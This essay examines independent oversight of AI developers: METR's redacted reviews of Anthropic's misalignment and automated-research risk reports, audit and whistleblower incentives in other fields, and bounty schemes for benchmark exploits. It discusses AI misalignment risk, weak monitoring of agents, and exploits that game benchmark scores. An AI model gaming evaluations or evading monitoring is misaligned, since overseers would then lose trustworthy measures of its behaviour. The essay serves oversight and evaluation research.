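A request for delay is weaker than a veto, since the evaluator can presumably refuse. But the evaluator may hesitate to refuse if it wants OpenAI's cooperation again soon. Delay also matters more in AI than in slower industries. If a new model replaces the old one within a few months, a critical report published two months late describes a product that customers will soon stop using.

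### Does METR publish criticism?

METR's review of 20 October 2026 is a useful test because METR wrote it under older, weaker terms. Anthropic had published a risk report arguing that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it.

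Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a criticism that an outsider with only the public version could not have made.

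Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who changed some wording and details while the company checked it but none of their conclusions. An evaluator can therefore publish serious criticism even when the company could stop it. But Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic on the main question, which made their review easier for the company to accept. Published reviews are also a biased sample when a company has a veto, because the public may never learn about the ones it blocked.

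Two further publications, on 5 November, disagreed with Anthropic about a more central matter, how much AI speeds up its research. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic had said that AI made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, indicates that the private version appears less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

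In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was thus publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about whether they had reached a threshold the company had set itself.

### More access, and more to redact

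The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of these arrangements. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which went beyond the narrow redactions it had described in October.

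METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than omitting evidence silently, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. But they still can't check the reasoning, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

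The chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the missing information or the unredacted report. White described the material as commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

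METR's published accounts allow a rough comparison with earlier cases. The table includes what METR removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, as listed by Lucas Sato, who works there.

| METR's work | What readers did not get | Effect on METR's conclusions, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5 | Details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report | None |
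| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Some supporting details, not all of them marked as missing | Not important, except where METR said otherwise |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | METR's review had no redactions | None |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR could give its conclusions but not most of their support |

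The four cases are too few, and their subjects too different, to establish a trend. But the October review relied on one internal document and had no redactions, while the November assessment drew on extensive private data and much of its evidence was removed before publication. This difference would be expected if evaluators with deeper access see more information that competitors would want. In at least the early 2026 report, METR also decided for itself which redactions were important enough to mention, which it calls a subjective judgement.

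All the cases in the table come from METR, which is unusually open for an evaluator. When Anthropic prepared changes to an earlier risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one in May 2026, with an appendix on the differences. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also disclosed that it had seen five passages missing from the public version of the risk report and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Commercial testers rarely explain what their clients removed, so researchers probably can't count the worst cases of softened findings, if there are any.

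### Whether access is worth the dependence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. In this view, Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company that employs thousands. METR receives free tokens worth millions of dollars, so refusing cash does not make it financially independent. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

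Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent money through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits that this cannot be proved. The connection does not show that anyone asked METR to be lenient with Anthropic, and such a request would be hard to reconcile with what METR published about the early warning threshold.

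The objection that access can be revoked is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, and Anthropic let this team in voluntarily. The team's right to publish protects the report it is writing now but does not guarantee it access for another one.

Testers who don't accept a company's terms often get no access at all. METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Its criticisms in October and November 2026 depended on internal documents that Anthropic chose to show it. Inside access can also lead directly to repairs. After a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, OpenAI extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning training of its most capable models.

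As a partial remedy, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. A company would then find it harder to benefit from choosing a friendly tester, because other scientists could see if the tester had ignored something. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

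This remedy works least well where the evidence is most sensitive. In the November assessment, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but outsiders could not see most of the strongest evidence for this. They therefore had to rely on METR's independence, which its critics doubt. A government body that could read the unredacted report could check the work without revealing trade secrets to competitors, but the Commons committee's letter shows that a request is not enough to obtain it. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.

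## What other fields learned from paying people to find faults

Until 2009, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had much the same power over their pollution auditors as AI developers have over outside testers. Each factory chose its auditor, paid for the audit and could hire someone else the next time. The state regulator and a group of economists then randomly selected about half of the factories in two industrial regions and changed the arrangement for them. This experiment provided some of the best evidence on whether auditors report more honestly when the company they audit no longer hires them.

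### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit with readings from three visits. As safeguards, the original rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

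Their experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 joined the new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the most accurate half $1,050.

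Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system. The table compares the two groups. Its last two rows show the share of airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a false reading attracts little attention.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
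| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Higher pay alone probably would not have achieved this. The new fee was about $420 above the usual price, but taking real measurements cost about $520 more than inventing them, so an auditor who expected no re-check would still have made more money by inventing them. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped too, since reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker because the researchers introduced the bonus for all of those auditors at the same time.

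The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants responded to honest audits only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

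The size of the fall is uncertain, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment also tested all the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the re-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

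Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and according to J-PAL the plants pay a fixed price. The audited company can therefore pay for the audit, as long as it chooses neither the auditor nor the price.

The Gujarat bonus rewarded accuracy rather than the number of violations found. An auditor who visited a clean plant and reported that it was clean could earn the full $1,050. Re-checking some of an AI tester's work would likewise help a donor interpret a year without findings.

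### Who exposes corporate fraud

Pollution auditors have to visit the plant whether or not they expect to find a problem, but most corporate frauds come to light only if somebody decides to speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first exposed each one.

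In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own board or management exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers about 15%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%, and shareholders 3%. Many of the people who exposed frauds had no financial stake in the company but had come across the evidence in their ordinary work.

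Dyck and colleagues compared industries to see whether money makes employees more willing to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Health care companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees are much more likely to qualify for this reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

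The share of lawsuits that courts dismissed, or that companies settled for less than $3 million, was lower in health care than elsewhere, which suggests that payment did not encourage baseless accusations. The difference in employee reporting remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies.

The comparison is still much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned companies to health care at random. The percentages imply that the sample had only about 17 health care frauds, of which employees exposed about seven. The sample also omits frauds that nobody discovered.

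Informers without a legal claim to a reward had trouble finding anyone to pay them. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, began betting against its shares but stopped when he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He gave his information to a short seller, who paid him nothing, and to a lawyer, who gave him a small consulting contract. A newspaper refused to pay him, and the government would not hire him as a consultant. Arrow described this difficulty, and the False Claims Act avoids it by setting the informer's share in law before anyone has to reveal anything.

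Speaking up also hurt employees and auditors. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way. The auditors who spoke up did not win significantly more new clients either.

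Journalists did better, as none of the 17 who broke a fraud story moved to a worse job within a year, compared with 12% of colleagues in similar positions. They wrote almost entirely for leading publications, and the media exposed a larger share of the biggest frauds than of frauds in general. Journalists thus gained the most reputation from exposing famous companies, much as researchers get more academic credit for finding flaws in famous benchmarks.

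### Rewards paid out of penalties

An informer who cares only about money should come forward if:

p × s × F > C

Here p is the chance that the case succeeds, s is the informer's share, F is the amount recovered, and C is the cost of coming forward, including any damage to the informer's career. If a case could recover $20 million, the informer's share is 20%, and the chance of success is 10%, the claim is worth $400,000 on average, which may not make up for a lost career. If there is no penalty to recover, F is zero and the informer gets nothing, however large their share.

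The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports the highest yearly total in the law's history. More than $5.3 billion of that came from cases started by private informers, who filed a record 1,297 new suits that year, up from 980. The sums are large partly because the law makes offenders pay three times the government's loss.

Not all of this money has been collected, because the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. That judgment was under appeal when the TAF Coalition, a whistleblower support group, reviewed the figures in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The coalition also reports, in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, that $2.29 billion of the total came from suits the government had declined to take over. An informer can continue such a case alone, so an official who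 is too busy or unconvinced cannot end it by doing nothing. Bounty hunters have no comparable right when a programme rejects their report.

This right to sue is being challenged in court. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled it unconstitutional, on the grounds that informers exercise government power without being properly appointed. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 but sent other constitutional objections back to the judge, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Similar challenges are pending in two more appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

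The SEC's reward scheme leaves the informer more dependent on officials, because the agency has to bring and win the case before it pays. It pays 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and about $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The 2025 money went to 48 people. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. Cases take years, so most of the people paid in 2025 had sent their tips earlier, but very few tips appear to ever earn anything.

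Payments then partly recovered. The agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but it had awarded more than $88 million by August. Awards for the full year were more than double those of 2025, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Future awards may be smaller, because the penalties that fund them have shrunk. The SEC obtained about $1.1 billion through enforcement in fiscal 2026, after a continued decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Equally good evidence therefore earns an informer less when enforcement is weak.

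### Short sellers who publish their evidence

Short sellers profit if the share price falls, so they need neither a penalty nor an official. Their difficulty, as Shleifer and Vishny described it, is staying in business until the price falls. Suppose a small fund believes a company's $10 shares are worth $6. It borrows 200,000 shares and sells them for $2 million. The company has 50 million shares, so the fund's sale hardly affects the price. If enthusiastic buyers push the price to $15 first, the fund is down $1 million and its backers may withdraw their money.

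The fund can instead publish its evidence as soon as it has placed its bet. Existing shareholders own far more shares than the fund could borrow, so if the evidence convinces them, their selling can correct the price. If the price drops to $7 within a week, the fund makes $600,000 before costs, and its backers have had little time to lose patience. The fund also avoids Arrow's problem, because it has already arranged to profit from the information it gives away.

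*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) documented this strategy in 124 American campaigns between 2006 and 2011. After a short seller published, investors looked up the company's official filings much more often, trading and volatility rose sharply, existing shareholders sold, and the share price fell. The increase in lookups suggests that many investors were checking the claims and not just panicking.

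Short sellers chose to run these campaigns, presumably because they expected them to work, so the results don't show that any small trader with good evidence could do the same. A falling price also doesn't prove the accusation was true. The fund in the example would make the same $600,000 from a convincing lie, as long as it bought the shares back before anyone exposed the lie.

This makes short sellers easy targets for lawsuits and investigations. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged Andrew Left, who published research under the name Citron, with securities fraud. They alleged that he used public recommendations to move share prices, then quickly closed his own positions. Left pleaded not guilty. A short seller who honestly changes their mind or takes a profit early now has reason to fear the same accusation.

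Raising money has also been difficult. Jim Chanos, who became famous for betting against Enron before its collapse, closed his hedge funds to outside investors in late 2023, after years of withdrawals had shrunk them to a small fraction of their former size. Hindenburg Research, one of the best-known publishers of accusations against companies, announced in January 2025 that it was closing. Its founder said no particular threat prompted the decision, so the closure is weak evidence of outside pressure.

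### Paying for errors in published research

A reader who finds an error in a scientific paper usually earns nothing. In 2024 the University of Bern in Switzerland started a programme called ERROR, which pays specialists to check influential published papers, including their data and computer code. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for the check and up to 2,500 more for finding errors, depending on how serious they are.

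Unlike most bug bounties, ERROR pays reviewers a fee even if they find nothing. Specialists can therefore afford to examine papers that are probably sound, and readers learn that somebody has checked them. The organisers also choose the reviewers, which should spare them the many worthless reports that curl received.

The programme also pays the papers' authors 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. This is small compensation for the time a check takes them. However, the authors have to agree to the check, and those who suspect a serious error in their paper have the most reason to refuse. ERROR also has no comparison group of unpaid reviewers, so its results don't show how many of the errors were found because of the payments.

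Economists have also paid researchers to predict which findings are wrong. In replication markets, traders bet on whether a repeat of a published experiment will give the same result. In 2015 the economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues reported on such markets for psychology studies, in which traders bet with money the team had given them. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 29 of the 41 studies with completed repeats (71%), counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the repeat would succeed.

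This is less impressive than it sounds. Only 16 of the 41 findings held up, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right 61% of the time. The traders did better than that, but with so few studies, luck could explain much of the difference.

The design of replication markets matters more for AI evaluation than the exact success rate. A replication contract pays out based on new data that other scientists collect, so traders have a reason to care whether the original finding was true. Contracts on Arena's leaderboard settle on the published ranking instead. Replication markets still need somebody to fund the repeat experiment, and a forecast alone does not correct the original paper.

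### The features that made payment work

The table lists the features that seem to have mattered most in these cases. The judgements about AI evaluation are inferences from the earlier examples.

| Feature | Where it helped | Does AI evaluation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The audited party does not choose the auditor or set the fee | Gujarat | Partly: donors and governments fund some testers, but developers decide who gets access |
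| Someone re-checks a random sample of the auditor's work | Gujarat | Rarely |
| Others can check the claim | Gujarat, ERROR, replication markets | Often for an exploit that anyone can run, seldom for findings based on confidential evidence |
| The finder gets a share of a penalty | False Claims Act, SEC awards | Almost never, because an inflated score by itself seldom leads to a penalty |
| The finder can continue without an official's help | False Claims Act | Only by publishing, which brings no payment |
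| The finder can bet on a price that falls when the truth comes out | Short selling | Almost never, apart from a few leaderboard contracts |
| The search earns a fee even if it finds nothing | Gujarat, ERROR | Yes in red-team contracts, no in most bounties |
| A new test settles the question on a known date | Replication markets | Rarely |

AI evaluation most resembles these fields where a claim is easy to check, as when an empty program scores 100% on a benchmark, and least where the reward for finding a fault depends on a penalty or a price. A company that knowingly used a false score to win a US government contract might be liable under the False Claims Act, but it would usually face no financial penalty for posting the same score on a public leaderboard.

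Independently chosen auditors and random re-checks need no market, but they are hard to copy without the power to make companies accept an auditor. The regulator in Gujarat could order a plant to accept one, and could close the plant or cut off its water and electricity if it refused. Even so, about three in ten of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. Testers such as METR depend on the developer's consent, so no one can assign an auditor to a developer that refuses.

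## Payment and funding schemes for finding AI evaluation flaws

Some ways of paying people to find evaluation flaws need only a willing sponsor, while others need a law. Anyone who runs a benchmark can offer money for flaws in it, but the regulator in Gujarat needed legal power to send auditors into factories. The table compares seven schemes, with entries inferred from how similar schemes work in software security and elsewhere.

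| Scheme | Who pays, and for what | Who verifies | Who repairs | Obstacle it reduces | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit bounty | The benchmark's sponsor, for a high score obtained without doing the tasks | Software that reruns the exploit | Maintainers, unpaid | Finders have nothing to sell | Collecting rewards with a public auditing tool |
| Refundable deposit | The reporter, who loses it if the report is false | The sponsor | Maintainers, unpaid | The cost of triage | Rejecting valid reports to keep deposits |
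| Repair budget | The sponsor, for a fix that works | Someone who attacks the repaired version | Maintainers, paid | Nobody pays for upkeep | Creating flaws in order to fix them |
| Regular audits | Maintainers or users, for a thorough search | A second auditor who re-checks a sample | Maintainers, ideally before release | Searches that find nothing earn nothing | Superficial checks |
| Multi-year funding | A donor or government, for several years' work | Outside reviewers | Maintainers, or the funded team | Performance-based funding | Doing too little between reviews |
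| Levy with assigned evaluators | All large developers, by law | A public body | The developer or the maintainers | Dependence on the tested company | Lobbying for lenient evaluators |
| Share of penalties | A developer that made a misleading claim | A court or regulator | The developer, by correcting the claim | Nobody can bet against a false score | Waiting while the offence grows |

### Paying for a score that nobody earned

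A sponsor can most easily pay for claims that a computer can check. Wang and colleagues designed BenchJack, their automated auditor, to aim for a high score because scores, unlike reported flaws, are easy to verify. A sponsor could use the same test for a bounty and offer, for example, $5,000 for any program that passes at least half of a benchmark's tasks without doing them. The program would have to obey the same rules as BenchJack's exploits, and the sponsor would run it on a clean copy of the benchmark.

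This removes most of the problem Arrow described, because the sponsor sets the price before it hears the idea and can't easily dispute a score that its own computer has reproduced. Sorting submissions would also take little work, though someone would still have to read each successful program, because a program containing ready-made solutions to every task would score 100% without exposing a flaw.

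Assessing errors in an answer key takes expert judgement, as it did for the bounty on Humanity's Last Exam. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*, the organisers promised to publish a list of reported errors and to pay within 30 days of confirming one, but kept the right to reduce or cancel any reward for any reason.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later noticed mistakes in the exam's biology and chemistry questions while testing its agents on them, without setting out to look for errors. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI then did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%, according to a LessWrong post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The bounty may have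 removed other errors, but it missed many.

An organiser could make such a bounty more reliable by giving up some of its discretion. For example, it could send the disputed question to two outside experts without telling them either answer, and promise to pay if both agree with the finder.

Some bounties cover failures that are even harder to define, such as bias. Longpre and colleagues list Twitter's 2021 bounty for bias in how its software cropped images, and a 2023 bounty by the group Queer in AI for bias concerning queer people. The sponsor of such a bounty has to explain in advance what it will count as bias, or hunters cannot judge their chance of a reward.

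### When a deposit keeps bad reports away

A sponsor that has to check reports by hand can ask for a deposit with each one. A reporter who cares only about money then submits a report if:

pR > c + (1 − p)d

Here p is the chance that the sponsor accepts the report, R is the reward, c is the cost of preparing the report, and d is the deposit, which the reporter loses only if the sponsor rejects it. Suppose R is $500, c is $1 and d is $10. A reporter with a 1% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of $5 and an expected cost of $10.90, including $9.90 from the deposit, so they don't submit. A reporter with a 50% chance has an expected reward of $250 and an expected cost of $6, so they submit. Without the deposit, both reporters would submit.

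The deposit also harms skilled reporters much less than cutting the reward does. In the earlier example, cutting a $1,000 reward to $700 drove away the specialist, who had an 80% chance of success, but not the sender of the $1 report. A $10 deposit stops the $1 report and costs the specialist $2 on average.

But a $10 deposit would not have stopped most of the bad reports curl received in 2025 if each had about a 5% chance of being valid. With a $500 reward, the sender of such a report could expect to receive $25 on average, at an expected cost of $10.50. To deter them, the deposit would have to exceed about $25, or about $262 if the reward were $5,000. Large rewards therefore need deposits that some honest students and researchers could not afford.

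The calculation also depends on how likely reporters think they are to be right. Someone whose chatbot keeps telling them that a bug is real may think they have a 90% chance of being right when they have 1%. They will pay the deposit, though they may become more careful after losing a few.

Several companies that run bounties for blockchain software already require deposits. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets the deposit at 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency). Reporters get it back if the flaw is real, even if the sponsor decides not to fix it, and lose it if the report is invalid. Code4rena also requires a working demonstration of the flaw. The sponsor normally judges the report, but the reporter can appeal, and Code4rena can appoint other judges if the sponsor agrees.

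Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a more lenient scheme. Each sponsor decides whether to require a deposit and sets the amount, for example $100. Reporters who make an honest mistake get their deposit back. Cantina keeps it for spam, repeated abuse, deliberately exaggerated severity, and reports that are clearly AI-generated. Penalising reports just for being AI-written would be a poor rule for benchmarks, because nearly everyone who sent curl good reports in spring 2026 had used AI.

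Ethereum, a blockchain network, requires reporters to destroy a small amount of its currency before they can submit a bug, with no refund even if the bug is real. This costs honest reporters more than a refundable deposit would, but it gives the organisers no reason to reject valid reports. A sponsor that keeps lost deposits would profit from rejecting valid reports, but it could remove that incentive by giving the deposits to a charity that neither side controls.

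These schemes address only some of the objections Stenberg raised on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, when curl decided not to charge reporters. A bounty company that already handles international payments and refunds can remove some of the extra work he expected, but a fee would still deter some honest reporters. A deposit also wouldn't have helped curl later in 2026, when it had too many good reports, because people with good reports expect their money back and so wouldn't be deterred.

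### Putting money aside for the repair

The Internet Bug Bounty set aside 20% of each reward for the project that had to fix the flaw. Under HackerOne's rules, the fund paid only after the project had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published a warning to users. This gave finders a reason to help with the fix, but they also had to wait for overworked volunteers to finish it.

A fixed 20% has little to do with how much work a correction takes. On a $5,000 reward, the maintainers would get $1,000, enough for ten hours of work at $100 an hour. Correcting one answer might take less than an hour, while moving a benchmark's grader to a separate machine might take weeks. The maintainers may also have to pay for computing to retest old models.

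A sponsor could instead estimate the cost of each repair and pay in two parts. If a repair needs 60 hours, the maintainers might receive $3,000 when they publish it and another $3,000 after a new attack fails. The second payment matters because most of the first repairs by Wang and colleagues stopped the old exploit but not a new one.

The sponsor also has to keep paying. When the Internet Bug Bounty paused, Node.js, a widely used open-source project, had to stop offering rewards after about ten years. The project's *Discontinuing Security Bug Bounties* explains that the volunteers who run it had no budget of their own for rewards.

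Epoch AI charges users for part of a benchmark's upkeep. It maintains a collection of unsolved mathematical problems with programs that check proposed solutions. According to its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI offers access to these programs for a fee, on the same terms for everyone, and uses the money to help fund new problems as models solve the old ones. This overcomes the public-good problem because Epoch AI can refuse access to anyone who does not pay. Maintainers have much less to sell when a benchmark's questions and grader are already public.

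### Checking before release, and again later

A benchmark is easiest to repair before it is public, because nobody has published a score yet and the maintainers can change the questions or the grader without retesting old models. The checklist by Wang and colleagues ends with attacks that designers should run at this stage.

Maintainers could pay an outsider a fixed fee to check a benchmark for flaws, and pay someone else to repeat a random part of the work, as researchers did in Gujarat. A careful auditor would then earn money even if the benchmark turned out to be sound. A careless one could still collect the fee without finding anything, so the results of the re-check would have to affect whether auditors got more work.

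FrontierMath shows that one early check is not enough. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the benchmark's makers estimated at release that 7% of the problems contained errors. The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed problems.

An expert audit of 30 problems chosen at random from the original 350 could have shown that the estimated error rate of 7% was too low. About 13 of the 30 would have contained errors, rather than the two that estimate implied. Even experts who missed half the errors would have had good reason to check the other 320 problems. At an assumed five hours per problem and $100 an hour, the audit would have cost $15,000.

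New audits would be most useful after the scoring software changes, when a much stronger model appears, or when scores rise suddenly. One person later found faults in Terminal-Bench 2 that its makers had missed, with help from an AI model that had not been available to them. Websites that rank models could encourage audits by including only benchmarks that have recently passed one.

### Funding that survives a year without findings

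Good testers will sometimes find nothing because no flaw exists. In the earlier example of the donor, a good tester had an 80% chance of finding an existing flaw and a poor one had 30%. If a flaw exists in half of all years, the good tester finds nothing in 60% of years and the poor tester in 85%.

A donor who stopped funding testers after one year without a finding would therefore drop most good ones in their first year. After three years, only about 22% of good testers would have found nothing, compared with 61% of poor ones. A donor who was initially 50% confident that a tester was good would be 41% confident after one year without a finding and 26% confident after three in a row. A three-year grant therefore gives the donor better evidence, and it also makes the tester's funding more secure.

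Multi-year funding has the same purpose as a hedge fund lockup, and it can likewise leave the donor stuck with a poor tester. To limit that risk, the donor could have outsiders repeat some of the tester's work each year, and could keep the right to end the grant for carelessness but not for a lack of findings. Where the team maintains the benchmark, the grant should also cover repairs, since most donors would rather announce a new test than pay to correct an old one.

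Evaluators have begun to set common conditions for their work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a 2025 proposal from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Evaluators can more easily insist on such conditions if they can afford to lose a client.

### A levy on developers

A government could make every large developer contribute to a common fund and let a public body choose the evaluators. If those developers earned $100 billion a year between them, a levy of 0.02% would raise $20 million, enough to pay 100 evaluators $200,000 each. No developer could leave others to pay for the work or reward a lenient evaluator with another contract.

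The public body would assign evaluators at random from those with the right expertise, pay them a fixed fee and have someone else re-check a sample of their work. It would also need the power to order developers to give evaluators access, because otherwise a developer could pay the levy and still refuse.

Developers would have strong reasons to lobby over who qualifies as an evaluator. The public body might also favour familiar tests over new ones, or struggle to hire people who could earn more at the companies they would be testing. Publishing the assignments and the results of the re-checks would make favouritism easier to detect.

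The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols, but it does not by itself stop developers from choosing the tester. Wohnig's group suggests a voluntary alternative for its PeerBench platform. A neutral body, such as the US standards institute NIST, would run the tests with money from modest entry fees and public funds, but developers that disliked the results could stop entering.

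### A share of the penalty for a misleading claim

A law could also make a developer pay a penalty for a seriously misleading claim about a model's abilities or safety, and give part of it to the person who exposed the claim. That person would then make a profit similar to the short seller's.

Deciding which claims deserve a penalty is difficult. A developer that reports a score in good faith from a flawed benchmark has made an error, not committed fraud. If the law punished such errors, developers might publish fewer results, or stop disclosing memorisation in footnotes because doing so would prove they knew of the problem. A sensible rule would require proof that the developer knew the claim was misleading, and would spare those who corrected it promptly.

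California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, bars AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, but the law gives no share to people who report violations. Even if it gave them 15%, the lowest share under the False Claims Act, an employee with a 10% chance of success would expect at most $15,000 from a single violation, far too little to risk a career for. An inflated programming score would also rarely count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

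### What 40 hours of work would earn

The schemes differ most in who bears the risk of an unsuccessful search. Suppose a specialist whose time is worth $100 an hour spends 40 hours looking for a flaw in a benchmark, at a cost of $4,000, with a 50% chance of finding one. For the two bounties, assume one rival is also searching, with an independent 50% chance of finding the same flaw, and that if both find it, each is equally likely to be first.

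| Scheme | Terms assumed | Expected income | Chance of earning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty at the sponsor's discretion | $5,000 to whoever reports first; the sponsor pays for 80% of valid reports | $1,500 | 70% |
| Exploit bounty with an automatic check | $5,000, split equally if both find the flaw | $1,875 | 50% |
| Share of a penalty | 2% of flaws found lead to a $2 million penalty; the finder gets 15% and has no rival | $3,000 | 99% |
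| Audit contract | A fixed fee of $4,000 | $4,000 | 0% |

The extra $375 comes entirely from removing the sponsor's discretion. Splitting the reward does not raise the specialist's average income, because each hunter would otherwise finish first half the time. To cover the specialist's costs, the reward would have to be about $13,300 in the discretionary bounty and $10,700 in the exploit bounty.

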